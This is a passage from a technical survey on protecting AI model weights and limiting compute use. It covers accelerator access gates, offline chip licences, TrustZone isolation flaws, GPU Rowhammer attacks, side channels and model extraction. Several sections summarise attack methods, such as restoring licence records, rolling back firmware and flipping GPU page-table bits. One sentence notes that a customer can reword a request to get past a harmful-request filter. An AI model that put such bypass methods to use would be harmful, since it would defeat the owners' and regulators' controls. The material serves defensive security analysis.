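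These counts mainly show that the circuit around the cipher works. They are little evidence of the cipher's strength, which rests on years of analysis by others. A formal proof is better evidence that the circuit works, because it covers every possible sequence of inputs, including a write that arrives during a check. El-Hadedy proved 33 properties of the gate's source code and then planted 12 faults in the code, such as a missing sequence comparison. The proof failed each time, as it should. It assumes the cipher is correct and applies to the source code rather than to the finished circuit.

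The hardware tests did not include mixtures of approved jobs. Every job on a test board used the same three addresses, so a mixture could have differed from an approved job only in its sizes. WADJET is also a preprint by a single author, and the hardware design files are not public.

Starting a sealed job takes about 13 microseconds, compared with 3 for an unprotected one. Most of the added 10 microseconds goes into copying the job to the gate, which takes 51 register writes instead of 12. The delay doesn't grow with the size of the matrices, and it was between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent of a job's running time. Over the 210 jobs in a full pass of the model, it adds up to about 2 milliseconds. El-Hadedy didn't measure how long the authority takes to seal a job and deliver it over the network, which could easily take longer than the check on a real system.

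### What the gate has to take for granted

The gate is secure only if untrusted software can't control the chip around it. On the Zynq-7000 family, ordinary software can reset the programmable logic, change its clock or load a different circuit that has no gate. A product would have to restrict these controls and the loading of the key to TrustZone's secure world. The prototype doesn't do this, and a provisioning program loads and locks the key in place of the trusted start-up software that the design assumes.

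The secure world still does less work here than in StrongBox and CAGE, where the monitor has to examine every job. El-Hadedy found no protection against repeated jobs in the StrongBox paper, and CAGE's use of version numbers to prevent rollback is only a proposal.

An approval fixes the addresses the accelerator reads from, but not the data stored there. In the tested system, the host's software loads the weights and inputs into memory, so it could put a different model of the same dimensions at the approved address, and the approved jobs would run it. The gate is therefore useful to a model's owner only if the weights are also encrypted and the host can't obtain the key.

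With that in place, single-use approvals could enforce a limit on sales. If an owner sells a thousand passes of this model, the authority would seal 210,000 jobs and then stop. Each job also needs a second sealed message to clear the accelerator's completion signal, which brings the total to 420,000 messages. That is manageable for a small accelerator with a nearby authority. On a data-centre GPU that runs many customers' programs, each approval would need to cover much more work.

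### Graviton: the same check inside a GPU

In Graviton, the early GPU design, Volos and colleagues could change the accelerator itself, so they put a similar check in the GPU's command processor.

When an application opens a protected channel, the command processor creates a new key for it and sends the key in encrypted form, together with a signed report on the GPU. The application encrypts each group of commands with this key and a counter, and the GPU keeps its own copy of the counter. If the host's driver drops, repeats or reorders a group, the two counters no longer match and the group fails authentication. This settles the earlier disagreement about Graviton in El-Hadedy's favour, because the design protects the order of command groups, although it does not track how a model's steps depend on one another.

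The command processor also takes over the GPU's page tables. The driver still chooses memory locations, but it must go through the command processor to make each page-table entry. The command processor records the owner of every 4 KB page and blocks any attempt to map a page that belongs to a different owner. On a GPU with 6 GB of memory, this record takes up 12 MB. Graviton therefore protects the data as well as the commands, while the WADJET gate is not designed to protect data.

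For limiting use, the more important difference is who holds the key. In Graviton, the user's application holds it, preferably inside a TEE on the host's processor. The counter stops the host from repeating the user's commands, but the user can issue as many new ones as he likes. In WADJET, an outside authority holds the key, so even the accelerator's regular operator can't create an approval. A model's owner could get the same effect from Graviton only by controlling the application that holds the key, for example by attesting it before releasing the weights.

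Volos and colleagues had to emulate the new functions in software, because the command processors of existing GPUs aren't programmable. They report a slowdown of 17 to 33 per cent. The lower figure, for a small image classifier, assumes a hardware decryption engine they did not build. Without it, training that classifier took 53 per cent longer. Launching a program securely took 9.2 microseconds, including 3 to decrypt the command. The researchers estimate that the engine would cut the decryption time to about 30 nanoseconds.

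### A licence for a quadrillion clock cycles

A regulator can control whether a card runs at all without approving each matrix multiplication. With offline licensing, a card works only while it holds a signed licence for a set amount of computation. The card checks the licence itself, so it doesn't need an internet connection. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), someone could carry the licence to a disconnected card on a physical drive.

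Here the adversary is the card's owner, who controls the host's operating system and can also open the machine, so the card's own firmware has to enforce the limit.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing scheme into the licence, a meter that counts the work done, and an action that the card takes when the licence runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy. The card could shut down or slow down. In a proposal from the research organisation RAND, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an unlicensed GPU falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

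*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the most detailed licensing scheme for existing hardware. Petrie measures the licence in clock cycles because every chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. NVIDIA had already restricted some of its cards in 2021 to discourage cryptocurrency mining. Petrie expects a licence to be simpler to build than that restriction, because the card doesn't have to recognise what kind of work it is doing.

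His licence is a small file with a card's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, all signed with the regulator's private key. The card uses it as follows:

1. At start-up, the card verifies its firmware and looks for a licence in its permanent memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this card, that the allowance is plausible and that the signature is genuine. The licence number must be higher than that of any licence the card has used before.
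3. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If the licence is valid, the card records its number as used, adds the allowance to the meter and begins normal work.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the card stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a card running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in about 7.7 days. If the owner switches the card off earlier, they lose the remaining cycles, because the meter's value isn't kept without power.

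The hardware must verify firmware, so that the owner can't install a version without the licence check. It must also refuse old firmware, because versions from before the licensing scheme have valid signatures too. Finally, it needs permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie infers from an NVIDIA product brief that the H100 has all three features, since a card can't refuse old firmware without storing the lowest version it accepts. How much of this memory is free for licence records isn't public.

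### Restoring an old licence record

Numbering licences in order gives no protection if the owner can change the card's record of the last number used. Suppose a card has used licence 41, and the owner receives licence 42 for 7.7 days of work. The table shows what happens if the card keeps its record in ordinary flash memory or in fuses, which it can burn but never restore.

| What the owner does | Record in flash | Record in fuses |
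|---|---|---|
| Copies the card's flash memory | 41 | 41 |
| Uses up licence 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Switches off and restores the copy | 41 | 42 |
| Submits licence 42 again | Accepted, since 42 is higher than 41 | Refused |

With flash memory, the owner can repeat this every week and run the card for a year on one licence. Signing or encrypting the record doesn't help, just as it doesn't for a count of uses that OP-TEE stores through Linux.

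Fuses solve the problem, but each card has a limited supply, which Petrie guesses might be tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence burns one bit and 100 are unused, each licence must last at least 18 days for the card to run for five years. The regulator then has to wait up to 18 days for a card to stop, and longer if the owner has saved several licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that an owner has used earlier licences before issuing more.

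The card can also work without a record. It generates a random number at each start, and the regulator signs a licence for that number only. The old licence stops working after a restart because the card generates a different number. WADJET achieves something similar with a new key for each session. With licences, however, the owner needs a new one from the regulator every time he switches the card on.

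Firmware can also be rolled back. Suppose version 5 introduces licensing, version 6 has a bug that lets the owner skip the licence check, and version 7 fixes it. A card that accepts version 5 or later can still load version 6. The regulator can refuse new licences unless the card attests that its minimum version is now 7. But refusal has little effect on an owner whose firmware ignores licences, so a single bad release could let owners bypass licensing on every card that accepts it.

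### The case for licences

A stolen card becomes useless within days or weeks, when its licence expires. A smuggler would have to keep filing false applications to renew it, and if an inspector found that cards had gone missing, the regulator could stop renewing their licences. In an emergency, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability in a new model, the regulator could withhold licences more widely.

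This works without sending anything to the card. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

Manufacturers could also gain, because governments that trusted the licences might allow sales to countries where they would otherwise ban them. O'Gara and colleagues think this could keep export controls from spreading to more countries, but they expect governments to want extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls.

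A licence for clock cycles is a poor way to control a particular model, because the owner of a licensed card can use the cycles to run any model. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a licence that names a model, a budget and a period. An issuer grants the licence online, and the accelerator then counts each use of the model offline. This would suit a company that sells, say, a thousand uses of a model, but the proposal is still theoretical. The card would also need a reliable way to identify the model it was running.

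### When the owner opens the card

Petrie concedes that his firmware design doesn't withstand physical attacks and relies on the expense of repeating them on thousands of cards. But O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data-centre use, so altering cards in bulk is evidently practical when the reward is high enough. They also observe that most of the usual chip security tools protect a user's secrets from outsiders, while a licence has to be enforced against the user, so these tools don't fit the problem well.

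A sealed enclosure that deletes the card's start-up key when someone opens it would help, but it would have to let out hundreds of watts of heat. It would also make repairs difficult, and in a cluster of thousands of cards even rare false alarms would interrupt work.

Petrie's later design spreads the check across the chip instead. It has up to 10,000 small circuits, each performing a simple, essential task such as addition or routing data. Each circuit creates its own random number, verifies its own licence and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops doing its task and the chip's results become wrong. An attacker would have to bypass most of these circuits on every chip without damaging the logic inside them.

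The circuits contain only the regulator's public key, so there is no secret to extract. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up roughly 0.5 per cent of an H100. Nobody has built such a chip, and new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace what customers already own. The issuer would also have to sign 2 billion licences a day if, as in one of Petrie's estimates, there were a million chips with a thousand circuits each and every circuit needed two licences a day.

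### When no licence arrives

Licensing meant to stop thieves from using a card can also lock out honest customers if the issuer's server fails. Power cuts make this worse, because cards in both of Petrie's designs lose their remaining allowance when the power goes out. Owners of the firmware version can keep spare licences on hand. In the version that uses random numbers, every card in the building needs a new licence from the issuer before work can resume, and the network may also be down.

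Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and planning for other routes, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. Longer licences make an interruption less likely but also give a thief more time. RAND's fall-back to 1 per cent at least lets the card report its state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions, but this requires the card to tell safe work from unsafe work, a requirement Petrie deliberately avoided.

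Losing the signing key would be far worse than an outage. If every copy disappeared, all the cards would stop for good once their licences ran out. If someone stole the key, they could sign unlimited licences. Backups protect against loss, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

### Who holds the signing key

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that a licence for general use in effect gives whoever signs it a remote off-switch for other people's computers. A government could use it against a company it dislikes or a country with which it has a trade dispute, and an attacker who broke into the signer's systems could use it too. Petrie would not let the card's manufacturer decide who gets a licence either, because it might avoid refusing its own customers.

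Several parties could share the power, and what they can prevent depends on how many of them must sign. If a signature from any one of five governments is enough, no single government can cut off a card, but the most permissive one can approve a use that the other four would refuse. If all five must sign, each has a veto. Petrie mentions requiring two-thirds of the signatures as a compromise.

Public distrust may matter as much as the rule. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s with a built-in way for US agencies to listen to calls. Concern about privacy and flaws in the technology kept it from wide use. The comparison is imperfect because a licence check doesn't need to read anyone's data, but customers would have to take the manufacturer's word that the check doesn't read theirs.

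Rival states may put little trust in a chip maker's assurances. A country that buys foreign cards can't easily rule out a hidden function in the licence circuit, and a country that relies on licences to restrain a rival can't be sure that the rival's chip makers left no way around them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips. Inspectors could cut open a sample of chips and compare the circuits with the published design, but the paper says a reliable way to do this still needs research. For existing hardware, it considers separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined more promising. It also recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action.

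### What products and laws require today

The nearest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy signed licences to unlock extra features of a processor they already have. Offline licensing would go further by making the whole card depend on a renewable allowance.

In the United States, the closest legislation is the Chip Security Act, which concerns where chips are rather than how much they compute. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections, company statements or location signals from the chip could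 all satisfy the requirement. The bill's definition of such a mechanism includes firmware, so a manufacturer could perhaps comply by using a licence that renews only after a location check, but the quoted text doesn't require one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

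The bill isn't law yet. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. It is packaged with two other chip bills. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) says the package covers lawmakers' oversight of exports, location trackers and China's access to chipmaking equipment. A card that reports its location would satisfy the tracking rules even if it had no limit on computation.

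## How the isolation has been broken

Key servers, job approvals and licences protect a model only while the trusted code stays isolated. TEE.fail, Fabricked and diverted connections undermine the checks that come before a key's release. Other attacks target the model while it is running, through the trusted software, the accelerator's memory, or the timing and traffic patterns that the computation produces.

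### From one bug to both worlds

*ReZone* (2022), which proposes a redesign of TrustZone's secure side, describes how an attacker can take over a whole device in two steps. Ordinary programs in the normal world may send requests to trusted applications, so the attacker first uses one to send a malformed request that exploits a bug in a trusted application, such as a licence service that reads the licence's length twice. From inside that application, the attacker then exploits a second bug to take over the trusted operating system.

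After the second step, neither world is protected. The trusted operating system can map any physical address into its own page tables, so whoever controls it can read and change the memory of Linux, every trusted application and the secure monitor. The monitor runs at a higher privilege level but can't prevent this, because TrustZone marks each memory request only as secure or normal, not with the privilege level of the software that made it.

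TZ-LLM keeps its decrypted weights in secure memory and trusts the secure world's operating system, so a flaw of this kind would expose the model. ASGARD's virtual machine runs in the normal world, where the same attacker could read it. CAGE and the extended version of StrongBox were designed with this attacker in mind.

Newer processors solve only part of the problem. A hypervisor at secure EL2 can confine a trusted operating system, but the hypervisor then has the same excessive power. Arm's CCA prevents the secure world from accessing realms and the monitor, but secure software can still control the normal world.

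### Seventy-six reported flaws

The ReZone team collected 80 critical reports of flaws in TrustZone systems and set aside four that lacked detail. They sorted the other 76 by the part that failed:

| Part with the flaw | Reports | ReZone would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted operating system | 36 | 34 |
| Trusted application | 12 | 11 |
| One of these two, unclear which | 21 | 21 |
| Cryptographic code | 4 | 0 |
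| Start-up code | 2 | 0 |
| Hardware | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary software bugs in the secure world account for 69 of the 76 flaws. The hardware flaw let the normal world access secure data directly. The reports the team discusses individually date from 2015 to 2018, so the table is weak evidence of how many flaws current devices have.

A bug can remain exploitable even after it has been fixed. A trusted operating system that checks only the signature on an application will load any version the manufacturer has ever signed, including one with a known flaw. If the host's operating system supplies the file, it can supply the old version and then attack it. To prevent this, the trusted side needs a minimum version number that the host can't lower, as it does for firmware and licence records.

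### ReZone: taking privileges away from the trusted system

ReZone is designed to limit what attackers gain when they take over the trusted operating system. It puts that system and its applications in a zone that can reach only its own memory and a buffer shared with the normal world. A device can have several zones, each with its own trusted operating system.

TrustZone's own filter can't enforce this, because the trusted operating system can change the filter's settings. ReZone adds a second filter that many chips already contain, one that distinguishes requests by the component that sent them. Only a small separate microcontroller can unlock this filter. A call to a trusted application then works like this:

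1. The monitor pauses the other processor cores, because the filter can't tell one core from another.
2. It empties the caches, because the filter sees only requests that leave the processor.
3. It sends the microcontroller a secret number to unlock the filter, then restricts the processor to the zone's memory and the shared buffer. The microcontroller locks the filter again.
4. The trusted operating system handles the request.
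5. When it finishes, a small part of the monitor that the zone can read but not change asks the microcontroller to unlock the filter, and restores normal access.

A hijacked trusted operating system can also send messages to the microcontroller, but it doesn't have the secret number. The monitor keeps the number in a register that only the monitor can read.

The team built ReZone on an NXP i.MX 8MQuad board with OP-TEE and Android. Switching into the secure world took 72.5 microseconds instead of 5.7. A Bitcoin wallet's operations took 1.49 times as long on average. Processing time for protected video rose by 0.4 per cent at 30 frames per second and by 7.7 per cent at 60, because a higher frame rate needs more calls. Grouping the calls greatly reduces the slowdown. In one encryption test, reducing the number of calls from 3,884 to 96 cut the running time from 3.65 times normal to 1.09 times.

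The delay would hardly affect a service that releases a model's key once, when the model loads. But if each of the 210 jobs in a pass of El-Hadedy's small language model needed its own call, the slower switch would add about 14 milliseconds per pass, compared with about 2 for his hardware gate. The other cores would also have to stop 210 times. When a test program called the secure world every 10 milliseconds, ordinary applications on the NXP board lost 13 per cent of their performance.

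The estimate that ReZone would contain 66 of the 76 flaws comes from reading the reports, not from running 66 attacks. Containing a flaw also doesn't always protect the secret. One of the 66 let an attacker recover information for unlocking a device. ReZone would keep that attacker out of the rest of the system, but the information would still leak. A model's owner should therefore give the key service its own zone, so that an attacker who exploits a bug in a video player can't reach the key.

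The team examined 17 chips and found suitable hardware in 13, including several from Qualcomm and NVIDIA. The chips from MediaTek and HiSilicon lacked it, and Samsung's documentation was not detailed enough to tell. ReZone still relies on the monitor and the microcontroller's software having no exploitable bugs.

### How much code has to be right

Fewer lines of code usually mean fewer bugs, so designers try to keep the trusted computing base (TCB) small. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives approximate sizes for its common parts:

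| Software | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| AMD's ROCm, the software for programming its GPUs | 10 million |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | 1.4 million |
| Arm's secure monitor | 500,000 |
| OP-TEE | 300,000 |
| Intel's manager for confidential virtual machines | 35,000 |
| Arm's manager for realms | 33,000 |
| Samsung's driver for its Exynos NPU | 17,000 |

These line counts depend heavily on the method. ReZone reports 30,000 lines for its modified monitor and microcontroller code combined, a small fraction of the survey's figure for the monitor alone. The survey probably counted code for many different chips, and a given device never runs most of that code.

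The code that provides the protection is often a small part of the code that users must trust. In NVIDIA's driver, Wang and colleagues found 9,612 lines for confidential computing, including 3,070 for attestation, 2,547 for access control and 2,456 for memory encryption. The user of a confidential virtual machine must also trust the rest of the driver, which has about 145 lines of general code for every line that implements the protection.

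A bug also does more damage in more privileged software. StrongBox, CAGE, ACAI and MyTEE, another Arm design, each add more than 1,000 lines to the secure monitor. Honeycomb, a design for AMD servers, adds 22,000 lines to a manager that was deliberately kept small. Wang and colleagues recommend moving such code to less privileged software. Portal, a design for GPUs on Arm chips, adds only about 100 lines to the monitor and 800 to the manager for realms, and puts other parts in virtual machines. Moving code this way may not reduce the total amount, but an attacker who finds a bug in the moved code gains less.

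The isolation also depends on the accelerator's own firmware. StrongBox, MyTEE and CAGE leave the accelerator's driver outside the TEE. According to the survey, a recent attack on designs of this type loaded malicious firmware into the accelerator's microcontroller, and that firmware could then steal or alter the protected data. A monitor that inspects the job and its page table can't detect this, because the firmware does the copying. Verifying the firmware before it runs fixes the problem. AMD and other manufacturers plan to build open-source roots of trust such as Caliptra into future GPUs, which would make this verification possible on more cards.

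### Data left behind by the last program

An accelerator can leak data without any bug in the TEE if nobody clears its memory between jobs. LeftoverLocals showed one program reading data that another had left in a GPU's local memory, the small, fast memory that a program's threads share while they run. The attacker only needed to run a program on the same GPU afterwards.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier attacks of this kind that recovered web pages and the outputs of machine-learning models. The outputs belong to the customer, but the model's owner has reason to worry too, because a layer's weights also pass through a GPU's fast memory during a multiplication.

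HETEE and ITX erase every kind of memory before the next program starts, so that it can't read data left by the previous one. Checking access to main memory is not enough, because local memory is inside the accelerator, where those checks don't apply. For the same reason, sNPU enforces its isolation boundary at the local memory.

### Rowhammer: changing memory without permission to write

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. Opening one row many times in quick succession drains charge from the neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacker reads only memory they are allowed to read, so page tables and filters don't block them, but these reads change data in the neighbouring rows.

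Researchers have known for more than a decade that repeatedly accessing one row of a computer's main memory can flip bits in nearby rows, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on a GPU. The team tested three NVIDIA GPUs, spending 30 hours on each bank, a section of the memory chip. They found eight flipped bits across four banks on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found none on an A100 data-centre card, which has HBM2e memory, or on a laptop's RTX 3080, which also uses GDDR6. Flipping bits in a model's weights reduced its accuracy, but the attacker couldn't yet read any data.

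Three attacks in 2026 went much further by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which are stored in the same memory as ordinary data. Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to page 74. If the bit worth 32 flips, the entry points to page 106 instead. If page 106 holds another page table, the attacker can rewrite it to map any address on the card.

In GPUBreach, Lin, Yan and colleagues used this on an RTX A6000 that several users' programs took turns using. The attacker needed only an ordinary account that could run GPU programs. The researchers read cryptographic keys and a language model's weights from other programs' memory. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80 per cent to zero.

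The researchers then took over the host. NVIDIA's driver trusts certain data that the GPU writes to buffers in the host's memory, and false values there let the attacker overwrite the Linux kernel's data and gain full control. The IOMMU didn't stop this, because the GPU has permission to write to those buffers. The researchers recommend that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU and keep page tables away from users' data.

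The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also gave an ordinary user control of the host, but only with the IOMMU switched off. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable, while newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory resisted the attacks. It presents the IOMMU as a remedy, which works against these two attacks but not against GPUBreach.

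### What error correction prevents

NVIDIA recommends error correction as the main defence. Its workstation cards appear to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the card repair one flipped bit in that group and detect two. If three or more flip, the card may change the wrong bit and continue with corrupted data. Error correction takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10 per cent. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud companies that offered such cards with error correction switched off by default.

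The first four attacks produced so few flips that two rarely fell in the same group. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, changed that with a more intensive attack, and compared it with the earlier ones. The flip rates below are for the RTX A6000 with error correction off:

| Attack | Flips per GB | Works with error correction on | Works with the IOMMU on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Not relevant | Less accurate models |
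| GeForge | 18 | No | Not shown | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Yes | Control of the host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | Not shown | Control of the host |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes | Control of the host |

Lin, Qu and colleagues report 94.8 bit flips per bank for GDDRHammer, while TechRadar's *Our work shows that Rowhammer, which is well-studied on CPUs* reports 129. Both figures are far below GPUThor's 14,311.

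With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. An attacker could use this to disrupt a service, but some errors also gave the attacker control. The researchers found one triple flip that the card did not detect, and used it to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Double flips were also useful because the card detected them but took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which could use the false data in the meantime. That version of the attack needed the IOMMU to be off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

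Lin, Qu and colleagues flipped bits in the memory of four NVIDIA Ampere cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all with GDDR6. They saw no flips on the cards they tried with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. This doesn't prove that those cards are safe, because better attacks raised the count on the A6000 from 16 flips per GB to more than 100,000 in about a year.

An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's error count becomes unreliable after a few thousand. A lasting fix has to be built into the memory, for example a counter for each row that triggers an early refresh of neighbouring rows. Authentication codes on memory would also reveal changed bits if they covered the page tables. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA in April 2026, and the company planned to publish a security notice on 25 August.

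### Would confidential mode have helped?

These experiments used Ampere cards, which predate the confidential mode NVIDIA introduced with the H100, so the results don't show whether that mode would withstand the attack. Lin, Yan and colleagues mark the mode as "unknown" in their list of settings and note that it still offers the memory-sharing feature their attack depends on. NVIDIA says in its notice that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be vulnerable to Rowhammer.

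Confidential mode wouldn't stop the bit flips themselves, because they happen inside the card's memory, behind the firewall that keeps the host out. But the attacker has to run a program on the GPU to cause them, and the host can't submit one from outside the confidential virtual machine. The more likely attacker is someone already allowed to use that virtual machine, such as a customer who can run programs on the GPU but has no right to read the model.

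GUARDAIN gives more protection here because its check of the program list ensures that the Huawei card runs only programs the model's owner approved. A customer who can send questions but not programs has far less control over which memory rows the card opens. A TEE that runs customers' own programs should therefore not rely on page tables alone to separate those programs from the weights.

### What timing and traffic reveal

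Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence, size or timing. Many accelerator TEEs exclude such side channels from their threat models, so a leak through one does not violate their stated guarantees, but it can still matter to a model's owner.

Lin, Yan and colleagues list earlier attacks that recovered parameters of machine-learning models (Spy in the GPU Box and LeakyDNN) and images from the screen (GPU.zip, Pixnapping and NVBleed). They cite only one attack on confidential computing, from Gu and colleagues' study of the H100, in which the host could follow the driver's activity and estimate the size of transfers.

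Data transfers between the accelerator and the processor can reveal a good deal about how people use a protected model. Each new token returns to the processor through the shared bounce buffer, so the host could probably learn the length of an answer by counting these copies. The pauses between them would show how fast the model runs, which gives a rough idea of its size. The individual weights don't affect the size or number of these transfers, so their values are much harder to learn this way.

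Other traces reveal more when an attacker combines them with a second weakness. In GPUBreach, the attacker inferred from a slower memory operation that the driver had just created a new page table, and used this to place the table next to vulnerable memory. In TEE.fail, the attacker relied on seeing the same encrypted value twice.

Attestation can leak information too. When a processor and an accelerator prove their identity together, the processor maker's attestation service may receive the accelerator's identifier, its firmware versions and the owner's security policy. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the two devices separately, or using cryptographic proofs that confirm a fact without disclosing the details.

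The simplest defence against spying through shared hardware is to give the whole card to one customer, as GUARDAIN and ITX do, but this doesn't hide traffic from the host. To hide the length of an answer, the software would have to send fixed-size messages at fixed times and fill the gaps with dummy data, which wastes capacity. This is rarely worthwhile, because most model owners care more about protecting the weights than the traffic pattern. A hospital might accept the wasted capacity to hide how often its doctors consult a model.

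### Refusing to run a job

Even perfect isolation can't make a hostile operating system run a job. Some TEEs for ordinary processors partly solve this problem. Hora uses a formally verified scheduler to give protected programs regular running time, and Aion runs a scheduler inside the protected environment so that programs get a fair share. Wang and colleagues think designers could adapt both to accelerators, though neither would help if someone cut the power.

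An ordinary user, not just the host, can crash a shared card about once an hour by repeating the GPUThor attack. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, the card would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which protects the other users. On a TrustZone device, a hijacked trusted operating system could also keep control of the processor instead of returning it to Linux, and ReZone doesn't prevent this.

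### Misuse by an authorised user

An access check controls whether a customer may use a model but doesn't restrict what the customer does with the output. If a company with a valid licence asks a model to write fraudulent emails, the attestation succeeds, the job matches its approval, and the card encrypts the result so that nobody else can read it. The encryption may make the misuse harder to discover, because the cloud provider can't inspect the company's requests.

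The model's owner can put a filter for harmful requests inside the protected software. If the filter is part of the measured virtual machine or on GUARDAIN's list of approved programs, the host can't remove it without failing the check. The TEE then guarantees that the filter runs, but not that it recognises every harmful request. A customer could still find a wording that gets past the filter without breaking the isolation.

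### Copying a model through its answers

A useful model has to give answers, and every answer contains some information about its weights. In the matrix example, the customer supplies M1, the model is M2, and the card returns the product M3. If the customer chooses an M1 with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, M3 is an exact copy of M2, so the customer gets the weights even though the card has followed every rule.

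A real model has many layers and often returns only text, so no single question reveals its weights. The customer can instead collect many questions and answers and train another model to imitate the answers. The copy won't have the same weights and may be worse, but it can do some of the same work, and it runs on hardware without an access check.

Isolation can't prevent this, because the customer uses only what he paid for. The owner can make it slower and more expensive by limiting the number of answers and by returning less detail, such as the chosen word without the probabilities of the alternatives. A counter that the host can't reset therefore helps here as well as protecting the owner's income, because a customer with a thousand uses has only a thousand answers to learn from. Several customers could still pool their answers.
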